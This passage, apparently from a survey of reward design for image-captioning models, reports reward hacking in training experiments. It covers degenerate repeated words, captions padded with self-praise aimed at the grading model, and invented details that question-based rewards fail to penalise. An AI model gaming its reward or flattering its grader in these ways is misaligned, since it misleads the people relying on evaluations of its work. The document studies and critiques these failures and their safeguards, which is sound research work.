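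After retrieval training with ordinary distractors, captions often moved closer to human ones on datasets that the captioner had not trained on. The CIDEr score of a captioner trained on Conceptual Captions rose from 37.0 to 53.2 on COCO. BLIP, which does not use CLIP to encode images, also improved, from 70.6 to 74.8 on Flickr. These gains are better evidence than a higher CLIP score would be, because CIDEr was not part of the reward. They probably occurred because the habits of web captions, such as calling a snowy plateau a "tourist attraction", don't help a listener identify the image. By contrast, a captioner that had already trained on CIDEr fell from 128.6 to 117.7 on COCO and rose by only 0.7 on Flickr.

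The listener may not be the only reason the captions are readable. Dessì and colleagues noticed no repetition or broken grammar, and attribute this to starting from fluent captioners. But the captioners that learned to write "area area area" were also fluent at the start. Dessì and colleagues used a learning rate a hundred times lower than Li and colleagues did, which probably helped.

Later work applies retrieval rewards to larger models. *Re³Cap* tests its method on vision-language models with 7 billion parameters and compares it with CIM, a 2026 method that searches for images using the caption and rewards similarity between the results and the original image. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) tries to preserve the same distinguishing details without scoring finished captions. Its loss, SimLoss, moves the captioner's internal representation of an image closer to a frozen image embedding.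 A captioner can't reduce this loss by adding stray words, but the loss doesn't measure fluency either.

### A penalty on distance

A more direct way to keep a captioner close to human language is to penalise it for moving away from its starting point, which likelihood training has already made fluent. Let $f_*(c)$ be the probability that the starting captioner gives caption c for an image, and $f(c)$ the probability after further training. The penalised objective is

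$$J(f)=\sum_c f(c)\,r(c)-\beta\sum_c f(c)\log\frac{f(c)}{f_*(c)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two captioners agree and grows when the new one favours captions that the old one thought improbable. To find the best captioner, define

$$f_r(c)=\frac{1}{Z}\,f_*(c)\,e^{r(c)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

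$$r(c)=\beta\log\frac{f_r(c)}{f_*(c)}+\beta\log Z$$

and putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(f)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_c f(c)\log\frac{f(c)}{f_r(c)}$$

The remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when f equals $f_r$. So $f_r$ is the best possible captioner under the penalty.

Suppose the starting captioner is a million times as likely to produce a good caption as a string of stray words, but the metric scores the string 0.1 higher. With β = 0.02, the good caption's advantage shrinks by a factor of $e^5$, or 148, and it remains about 6,700 times as likely. With β = 0.005, the factor is $e^{20}$, and the string becomes almost 500 times as likely as the good caption. The penalty therefore works only if β is large enough to offset the metric's error. It also holds back good captions with unusual words, because it depends only on how unlikely the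 starting captioner was to produce them.

*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) applies the penalty at every word, so the captioner gets a signal at each step. The paper's reward combines METEOR with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's word vectors. Both scores are available only once the caption is complete.

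### From the penalty to a ranking loss

*Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiCO, which builds the penalty into a loss that needs no reinforcement learning. At each training step, the captioner generates five captions for an image, and an evaluator such as PAC-S scores them. The highest-scoring caption is the winner $w$, and the other four are the losers $l_i$.

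A standard model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that one caption beats another to $\sigma(r(w)-r(l))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. DiCO compares the winner with a weighted average of the losers, with weights $\gamma_i$ that add up to 1. It then replaces each reward with the expression for r(c) above. The term β log Z is the same for all captions of one image, so it cancels, and the loss becomes

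$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(w)}{f_*(w)}-\beta\sum_i\gamma_i\log\frac{f_\theta(l_i)}{f_*(l_i)}\right)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the captioner in training. Ordinary gradient descent can minimise this, because the five captions are fixed text and the loss depends on θ only through their probabilities.

The weights $\gamma_i$ grow steeply with the gap between a loser's score and the winner's. If the winner scores 0.84 and the losers score 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, the last one gets 95 percent of the weight. The captioner therefore learns mainly from the contrast between its best and worst captions.

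β acts as a brake. The push on the probabilities is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the quantity in the large brackets. At the start m is 0 and the factor is 0.5. With β = 0.2, the value used in most experiments, it falls to 0.12 once the winner has gained a factor of 22,000 in probability relative to the losers. With β = 0.05 it would still be 0.38.

The loss constrains the captioner more loosely than the penalty it comes from. It depends only on the gap between the winner and the losers, so it doesn't change if all five captions become less probable by the same factor. The loss and the penalty have the same solution only when the captioner fits the implied rewards for all possible captions, but training uses only five at a time.

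### PAC-S and CIDEr together

Moratelli and colleagues compared DiCO with self-critical training on the same Transformer captioner. An automatic classifier supplied the grammar figures.

| Training | Reward | CIDEr | PAC-S | Right image first | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | – | 126.6 | 0.831 | 27.7% | – |
| Self-critical | PAC-S | 51.1 | 0.862 | 46.7% | 72.6% |
| DiCO, one loser | PAC-S | 109.5 | 0.861 | 41.4% | – |
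| DiCO, four losers | PAC-S | 89.1 | 0.877 | 50.9% | 94.3% |
| Self-critical | CIDEr | 143.3 | 0.826 | – | – |
| DiCO, four losers | CIDEr | 143.5 | 0.831 | – | – |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence for DiCO. Both captioners reached almost the same PAC-S, but self-critical training lost 75 points of CIDEr while DiCO lost 17. With four losers, DiCO raised PAC-S further but lost another 20 points of CIDEr. Raising β to 0.3 had the opposite effect, with CIDEr above 100 and a lower PAC-S. When CIDEr was the reward, the safeguard did not hurt performance.

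Moratelli and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with PPO, an algorithm commonly used to train chat models. With PAC-S as the reward, CIDEr fell to 2.0 and PAC-S itself fell to 0.790, below its starting value. Reward hacking would have raised PAC-S, so this run seems to have failed, which makes it a poor comparison for DiCO. Using a reward model trained on about 50,000 captions with human ratings also gave a poor result, a CIDEr of 57.9, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of data.

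Keeping a captioner close to human language does not make its captions accurate. The failures shown in the DiCO paper include captions in good English that describe balloons as kites and a seal as a stuffed animal.

### Raters, related metrics and length of training

Four of the captioners trained on similarity rewards can be compared directly because they use the same CLIP image features and COCO test images.

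| Training | CIDEr | Right image first |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 109.8 | 21.2% |
| PAC-S, self-critical | 32.2 | 44.3% |
| CLIPScore and grammar head | 71.0 | 35.3% |
| Self-Cap | 72.0 | 37.7% |
| DiCO with PAC-S | 79.8 | 44.3% |

DiCO looks best, but its lead in retrieval probably comes from PAC-S. With CLIPScore as the evaluator, it retrieved the right image 37.5 percent of the time, about the same as Self-Cap, though its CIDEr of 78.9 was still higher. Self-Cap's advantage over the older grammar head is also small.

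Both columns are imperfect tests. CIDEr penalises correct details that are missing from the reference captions, and the retrieval test uses CLIP, which is also the basis of every similarity reward in the table. Li and colleagues warn that embedding-based metrics are not a fair test of a captioner trained on the same embeddings. Their warning applies to much of the evidence for these safeguards, including Chaffin and colleagues' retrieval results.

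Only two of the methods in this section have been evaluated with people. Dessì and colleagues' retrieval test with people is the more convincing evaluation because it shows whether a person can use the captions. Moratelli and colleagues had more than 50 people choose between DiCO's captions and those of seven other systems on COCO images, counting a tie as half a vote for each side.

| DiCO against | More helpful to someone who can't see the image | More correct |
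|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, self-critical | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| CLIPScore and grammar head | 58.7% | 63.3% |
| PAC-S, self-critical | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| BLIP-2, a much larger model | 50.9% | 51.4% |

The study collected about 3,000 judgements over seven systems, so each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly five points or more. The preference for DiCO over self-critical training on PAC-S is therefore modest for helpfulness and clearer for correctness. The study didn't include the captioner that DiCO started from, so it can't show whether people thought the training had improved the captions. Li and colleagues, Chaffin and colleagues and the Self-Cap paper report no human ratings.

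The modest preference also depends on when training stopped. Moratelli and colleagues kept the version of each captioner with the best reference-based score on validation images. For self-critical training on PAC-S, that was the version after the first pass, before most of the damage occurred. Stopping early is therefore also a safeguard, but detecting the decline requires reference captions. In a longer run, the caption for an image of people with umbrellas ended in "holding pink umbrellas in rain" after 10,000 updates and in "outside surface poles surface poles" after 100,000.

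The safeguarded captioners have not been tested as severely. DiCO's training curves show a limited fall in CIDEr while the reference-based score rises, which is encouraging. Chaffin and colleagues trained for five passes over the data, and Dessì and colleagues made 24,000 very small updates on COCO. None of these studies kept training until its safeguard failed, so their results don't show whether the safeguards prevent reward hacking or only slow it down.

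## Rewards for long, detailed captions

The rewards described so far scored captions of ten to twenty words, and they work poorly on the paragraphs that vision-language models write. When the references are ten words long, CIDEr-D's length penalty cuts a 40-word caption's score by a factor of more than 100,000. CLIP's text input is limited to 77 tokens, so a captioner trained on CLIPScore could write anything after the first few sentences without changing its reward.

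SPICE has no length limit, but five short references contain too few facts to check a long caption. Suppose the references merge into a graph of 15 tuples, and a paragraph-long caption has 60 tuples, including all 15. The caption's SPICE score is 2 × 15/(60 + 15), or 0.40, whether its other 45 tuples are true or invented.

Longer references solve only part of the problem. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing et al., 2026) argues that BLEU and ROUGE work poorly on long, complex captions. *VCap* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) argues that a reward for similarity to a reference is highest when the caption makes exactly the same claims as the reference, including its mistakes. The rewards introduced in 2025 and 2026 instead use other models to grade a caption, answer questions using it, or check its claims one at a time.

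### Captions written for the grader

The simplest new reward is a score from a judge model. Judge models rank captioners much as people do, but that agreement was measured on captioners that had not been trained to maximize the judge's score.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on grades from two judges. With UnifiedReward as the judge, the model's captions shrank until it wrote only ":description". The researchers attribute this to the judge's training data, which included many short captions from text-to-image collections. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B graded its own captions, it wrote long passages only loosely connected to the image.

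The effect of the padding was measured with Prism, a test in which a text-only model answers questions about an image from its caption. The average score fell from 39.9 to 38.4 with the first judge but rose to 42.5 with the second, so the padded captions were still somewhat more useful than the originals.

A caption can also include text aimed at the grader. *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model to describe line charts, using grades from a 14-billion-parameter text model. One of the resulting captions goes through the data points and then adds several sentences of self-praise, such as "all details are precise and complete".

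The share of reference captions implied by the trained captioner's text fell from 30 to 12 percent on one benchmark and from 35 to 3 percent on another. The captions were padded with self-praise, but they still contained useful numbers. When a second model had to forecast or reconstruct the data from the text alone, this captioner came second in five of eight tests among the captioners that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned.

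Designers now write warnings into the judge's prompt. In a baseline prompt from *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judge is told not to reward length or flowery style by itself and to penalise "strategic hedging". VCap's judge is told to penalise remarks such as "no detail or object is omitted". These warnings cover only the faults that designers anticipated, as did the artificially damaged captions used to train earlier metrics.

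### VCap

VCap also gives its judge a reference caption to work from. The judge, a frozen vision-language model, looks for facts that the candidate leaves out and for claims on which the two captions disagree. It settles each case by checking the image, so a mistake in the reference shouldn't count against the candidate. It then writes a short analysis and gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality. The reward is

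$$r=0.05\,s_{\mathrm{corr}}+0.04\,s_{\mathrm{comp}}+0.01\,s_{\mathrm{text}}$$

A caption with scores of 9, 6 and 8 gets a reward of 0.77. If the captioner adds several rambling paragraphs that raise completeness from 6 to 8 and lower text quality from 8 to 5, the reward rises to 0.82, because one point of completeness counts as much as four points of text quality.

Lu and colleagues argue that even a weak reference can train a strong captioner. In their model an image has N facts, of which the reference mentions m at random, and the candidate states c facts correctly and e wrongly. The probability that the candidate covers the whole reference, and the probability that none of its errors concerns a fact in the reference, are

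$$P_{\mathrm{comp}}=\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i}\qquad P_{\mathrm{corr}}=\prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

With ten facts in the image and two in the reference, $P_{\mathrm{comp}}$ is 0.22 for a caption that states five facts, 0.62 for one that states eight and 1 for one that states all ten. With four facts in the reference, the caption with eight facts scores only 0.33. A reference with more facts therefore makes the reward steeper, but the caption with all ten facts still scores highest.

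The "at random" assumption is the weak point because people and models mention the obvious things first. The first references also came from the same model that VCap then trained, so if that model does not detect the blue sign in a street scene, its references won't mention it.

The captioner was Qwen3-VL-8B, and the training set had about 29,000 images. After one round of GRPO, the trained captioner wrote new references, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on those. The table shows coverage and factuality from CapMAS and recall and precision from DecapBench, two benchmarks that use judge models.

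| Captioner | Coverage | Factuality | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 71.3 | 76.3 | 55.6 | 82.7 |
| VCap, first round | 74.0 | 81.5 | 58.8 | 87.8 |
| VCap, second round | 74.2 | 86.4 | 60.9 | 86.4 |
| First round, judge without the reference | 70.2 | 76.3 | 53.2 | 85.8 |
| First round, judge without the image | 73.8 | 81.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9 | 82.0 | 60.1 | 86.3 |

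These large gains put a small open model level with or ahead of GPT-5.4. The paper says the second round improved every metric, but precision fell by 1.4 points. The two rows with a restricted judge also fit the theory poorly. Most of the benefit disappears when the judge is not given the reference, but factuality hardly changes when it is not given the image, which is supposed to settle the disputes.

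VCap is also the only one of the new rewards here with a substantial human evaluation. For each of 500 images, a judge model compared captions from five captioners and listed possible omissions and errors. Human annotators then decided which of these were real.

| Captioner | Mean rank | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCap, second round | 2.27 | 4,137 | 494 | 1,511 |
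| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.81 | 6,964 | 576 | 446 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 2.85 | 4,289 | 442 | 497 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.47 | 9,749 | 593 | 351 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.58 | 7,997 | 996 | 372 |

VCap ranks first and makes very few errors for the length of its captions. But its captions are three times as long as Seed's and leave out only 4 percent less. The method also favours the longest captions, because it counts an omission when a caption lacks a fact that appears in another captioner's text. The other four captioners were checked against VCap's 1,511 words, while VCap was checked against captions of at most about 500.

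The VCap reward agreed with the human ranking on 61.1 percent of caption pairs, counting ties as agreement. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50 percent for guessing, but counting ties this way raises the chance level above that.

The paper shows how the caption of one photograph, of a flowering tree in a street with three pedestrians, changes over both rounds. The original model wrote four paragraphs about it. The caption from the second round is much longer and describes the framing as "intimate and slightly voyeuristic". It mentions three pedestrians and then a single pedestrian further to the right, apparently counting one person twice.

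### Answering questions from the caption

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, avoid grades altogether. They reason that a good caption should let someone who can't see the image answer questions about it. Their reward works as follows:

1. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes multiple-choice questions about each training image.
2. A smaller one answers every question with the image and again without it. A question stays in the set only if the first answer is right and the second is wrong, which removes questions that general knowledge can answer.
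3. The captioner writes a group of captions for the image without seeing the questions.
4. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters answers questions from each caption, with the options in random order.
5. The share of correct answers is the caption's reward, and GRPO compares the rewards within the group.

As an example, the text-only model gets four invented questions about the plane photograph, with four options each: what the plane is flying over, what trails behind it, what covers the mountain and what colour the sky is. We assume that the model always uses the caption where it can and otherwise guesses, with a one in four chance of being right.

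| Caption | Questions it settles | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A plane flying over a mountain | 1 | 0.44 |
| A plane trailing smoke flying over a snowy mountain | 3 | 0.81 |
| The same, with "under a blue sky" | 4 | 1.00 |
| The same again, with "and two dogs beside a tent" | 4 | 1.00 |

The invented dogs don't lower the reward because no question is about them, and even a wrong answer lowers it only slightly. If the second caption also called the sky grey, its reward would fall from 0.81 to 0.75, while the right colour would raise it to 1.00. Guessing therefore raises the reward on average when the chance of being right is more than one in four. The real threshold is probably lower, because the filter removes questions that a model tends to guess correctly.

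Since the captioner never receives the questions, its best strategy is to mention everything they might cover. This may explain why the method needs so few questions. In an experiment on 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average Prism score from 40.6 to 48.0, and three per image raised it only to 48.5.

The original CapRL reward had no term for length. Yang and colleagues, who extended the method to video, found that captions kept growing during training until more than 30 percent of them hit the length limit. CapRL++ therefore adds a second reward for a caption of ℓ tokens:

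$$R_{\mathrm{len}}=\begin{cases}1 & \ell\le 2048\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{\ell-2048}{1024} & 2048<\ell\le 3072\\[2pt] 0 & \ell>3072\end{cases}$$

A caption of 2,560 tokens gets 0.5. With this penalty, caption length stabilized during training, and scores on several video benchmarks stayed about the same with shorter text. But the 2,048-token threshold is roughly 1,500 words, so the penalty prevents extremely long captions but has no effect on a 400-word caption that could have been half as long.

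### What the question reward bought

Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 75,000 images, including charts and documents. The model's Prism average rose by 8.4 points to 48.3, level with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is 24 times its size. The gain is large, but Prism is almost the same task as the reward, and both use a text-only model of the same size to answer the questions.

Training other models on the captions is a more independent test. Yang and colleagues replaced the original captions in two collections of about a million images each with ones from the trained captioner. Pretraining models on the new captions instead of the originals raised their average score over twelve benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 with the first collection and from 57.1 to 59.9 with the second. Neither team reports human ratings of the captions.

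An outside test shows that CapRL's training made captions worse for readers. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, tested the published CapRL-3B on three benchmarks. On CaptionQA, which also tests whether a caption can answer questions, CapRL-3B scored 12.6 points higher than the model it started from. On CapArena, where a judge model compares whole captions, it scored −50.6, down from −34.0 for the starting model (0 means as many wins as losses). Average caption length tripled, from 131 to 403.

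The evidence that the question reward makes captions false is less clear. On one benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. On video, training raised a 4-billion-parameter captioner's object recall from 29.9 to 54.8 but lowered its precision from 80.3 to 70.6. The researchers attribute the fall partly to invented details and partly to true details missing from the references, but the scores can't separate the two.

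The reward also depends on the quality of the questions. Zhang and colleagues found that only 28 percent of the questions a vision-language model wrote about time-series charts passed a check against the data. They trained a captioner on the questions that passed, then tested whether another model could use its captions to pick the right series out of four. The trained captioner did worse on this test than the untrained one. The one caption they print from the trained captioner mentions 21 points in time but no values.

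LineupRL uses that task of picking the described series from a set of alternatives as its reward, much like the retrieval rewards for short captions. Poorly chosen alternatives can make this reward misleading. With random alternatives, the captioner earned a higher reward than with similar ones but wrote worse captions, because stating the rough level of the series was enough to identify it.

### Separate rewards for coverage and truth

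*CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a captioner on a question reward and tracked the accuracy of its claims. Late in training, accuracy dropped markedly while the reward kept rising. They concluded that the captioner was inventing details that the questions didn't cover, and they added a second reward for the accuracy of its claims.

The completeness reward is the share of questions that a judge model answers correctly from the caption, as in CapRL. For the correctness reward, a model splits the caption into single claims, and a judge that sees the image gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. The reward is the average of these scores. The total is

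$$R=\alpha R_{\mathrm{comp}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\mathrm{corr}}$$

with α = 0.05. In the plane example, suppose the judge gives true claims 1 and false ones 0. A caption with eight true claims that adds two false ones about dogs and a tent would now see its correctness fall from 1.0 to 0.8.

Correctness gets 95 percent of the weight in this formula. Tang and colleagues explain that they set α, the weight on completeness, low because hallucinations are rare. Presumably, this means most captions of an image have similar correctness scores. If completeness varies by 0.20 within a group of captions and correctness by only 0.02, the weighted differences are 0.010 and 0.019, so both still influence training.

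The captioner, Qwen3-VL-2B, is the smallest in this section. It trained on 44,000 images with an average of ten questions each, and four models wrote the questions to widen the range of what they covered. Its Prism average rose from 50.1 to 52.8, slightly above that of Qwen3-VL-32B, and its CapArena score rose from 41.4 to 46.4. Its average on a set of hallucination tests rose only from 70.2 to 70.6. All of these scores come from models, and the paper reports no human evaluation.

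Tang and colleagues also trained with each reward alone. On images from OCRBench, a benchmark for reading text in images, training on correctness alone improved accuracy but lowered the Prism score from 50.2 to 40.5. A captioner can avoid mistakes by leaving out text that is hard to read. On charts, training with either reward alone did not harm the quality that the other reward measures, so the trade-off depends on the images.

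The correctness check covers at most five claims per caption, while a long description may contain dozens. The judge is Qwen3-VL-2B, the model the captioner started from, so it is likely to make the same mistakes as the captioner, such as misreading a sign.

### Fewer objects, fewer mistakes

COCO's annotations can replace the judge for checking objects. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* first tests a reward of 1 − CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are in the image. A captioner can raise this share by mentioning fewer objects.

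Suppose an image contains six objects. One caption names five of them and invents two more, and another names a single object correctly. If the score is the fraction of named objects that are in the image, the first caption gets 5/7, or 0.71, and the second gets 1.00. The paper addresses this with the Object Consistency Score (OCS), which is SPICE's F1 formula with objects in place of tuples. It equals $2m/(n_c+n_I)$, where $m$ is the number of correct objects, $n_c$ is the number of objects in the caption and $n_I$ is the number in the image.

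The first caption now scores 10/13, or 0.77, and the second 2/7, or 0.29. Removing the two invented objects from the first caption would raise its score to 10/11, or 0.91.

The main experiment uses InstructBLIP, whose language model has 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained only a short learned prompt and froze the rest of the model. They also added a KL penalty, partly to stop the captioner from producing bare lists of objects.

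| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| 1 − CHAIRi | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| OCS | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

The CHAIR reward removed most of the invented objects but also most of the real ones, while OCS kept nearly all the real ones. Average caption length fell from 110 to 81 tokens, and SPICE stayed at about 11. The method worked nearly as well with objects from an automatic detector, and 22.3 percent of those captions contained an invented object. The paper reports one training run per model and no human ratings.

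OCS scores only which objects a caption names. In one example, the original model describes a pair of zebras playfully fighting, and the OCS-trained model describes several zebras, some "standing on top of each other" and others running around. At least one caption must be wrong, but OCS gives both the same credit for "zebra".

### SPICE's trade-off with better evidence

OCS and SPICE use the same formula, but training on SPICE produced rambling captions, while training on OCS made captions shorter. The size of the scores probably explains the difference, because adding a guess raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is more than half the current score. SPICE scores are so low that almost any guess was worthwhile. OCS training reached precision and recall that correspond to a score of about 0.80, so a guess must be right more than 40 percent of the time to raise the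 score.

Unlike SPICE, rewards such as CCCaption's check a claim against the image, so they don't penalize a true detail missing from the reference captions. Omissions are harder to handle because measuring them still requires a list of what the caption should contain, such as a set of questions, a reference caption or COCO's 80 object categories.

BalCapRL combines several of these ideas. It splits the candidate caption and a reference written by GPT-5-mini into single claims. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the candidate covers. Precision is the share of the candidate's claims that are true and "pointable", meaning that a person could point to what they describe in the image. VCap's "slightly voyeuristic" framing would fail this test, as would praise of the caption itself. A language model also scores clarity, fluency and coherence, but this score drops to zero if the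 caption is much shorter or longer than the reference. Unlike the limit in CapRL++, this length limit can affect a caption of ordinary length.

Ye and colleagues also standardise each reward within the group of captions before adding the rewards together, so that the one that varies most can't dominate the sum the way CIDEr did in SPIDEr. As in GRPO, standardising can magnify differences that are only noise.

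The training images came from ShareGPT4V, a collection of about 90,000. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 5.0 points on CaptionQA, less than CapRL's 12.6, but it gained 30.2 on CapArena, where CapRL lost 16.6. Its average caption length rose only from 131 to 175. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 4.2 points on CaptionQA and 14.8 on CapArena.

Counting claims doesn't account for how much each one matters. For the plane photograph, a caption that omits the plane and one that omits the colour of the sky can lose the same amount of recall. CIDEr, by contrast, gave more credit for what most writers mentioned. VCap's judge is prompted to pay more attention to the main subjects, but the prompt doesn't specify how much more. The annotators in VCap's human evaluation checked omissions and errors one by one, so their results don't show whether people would choose to read a 1,511-word caption.
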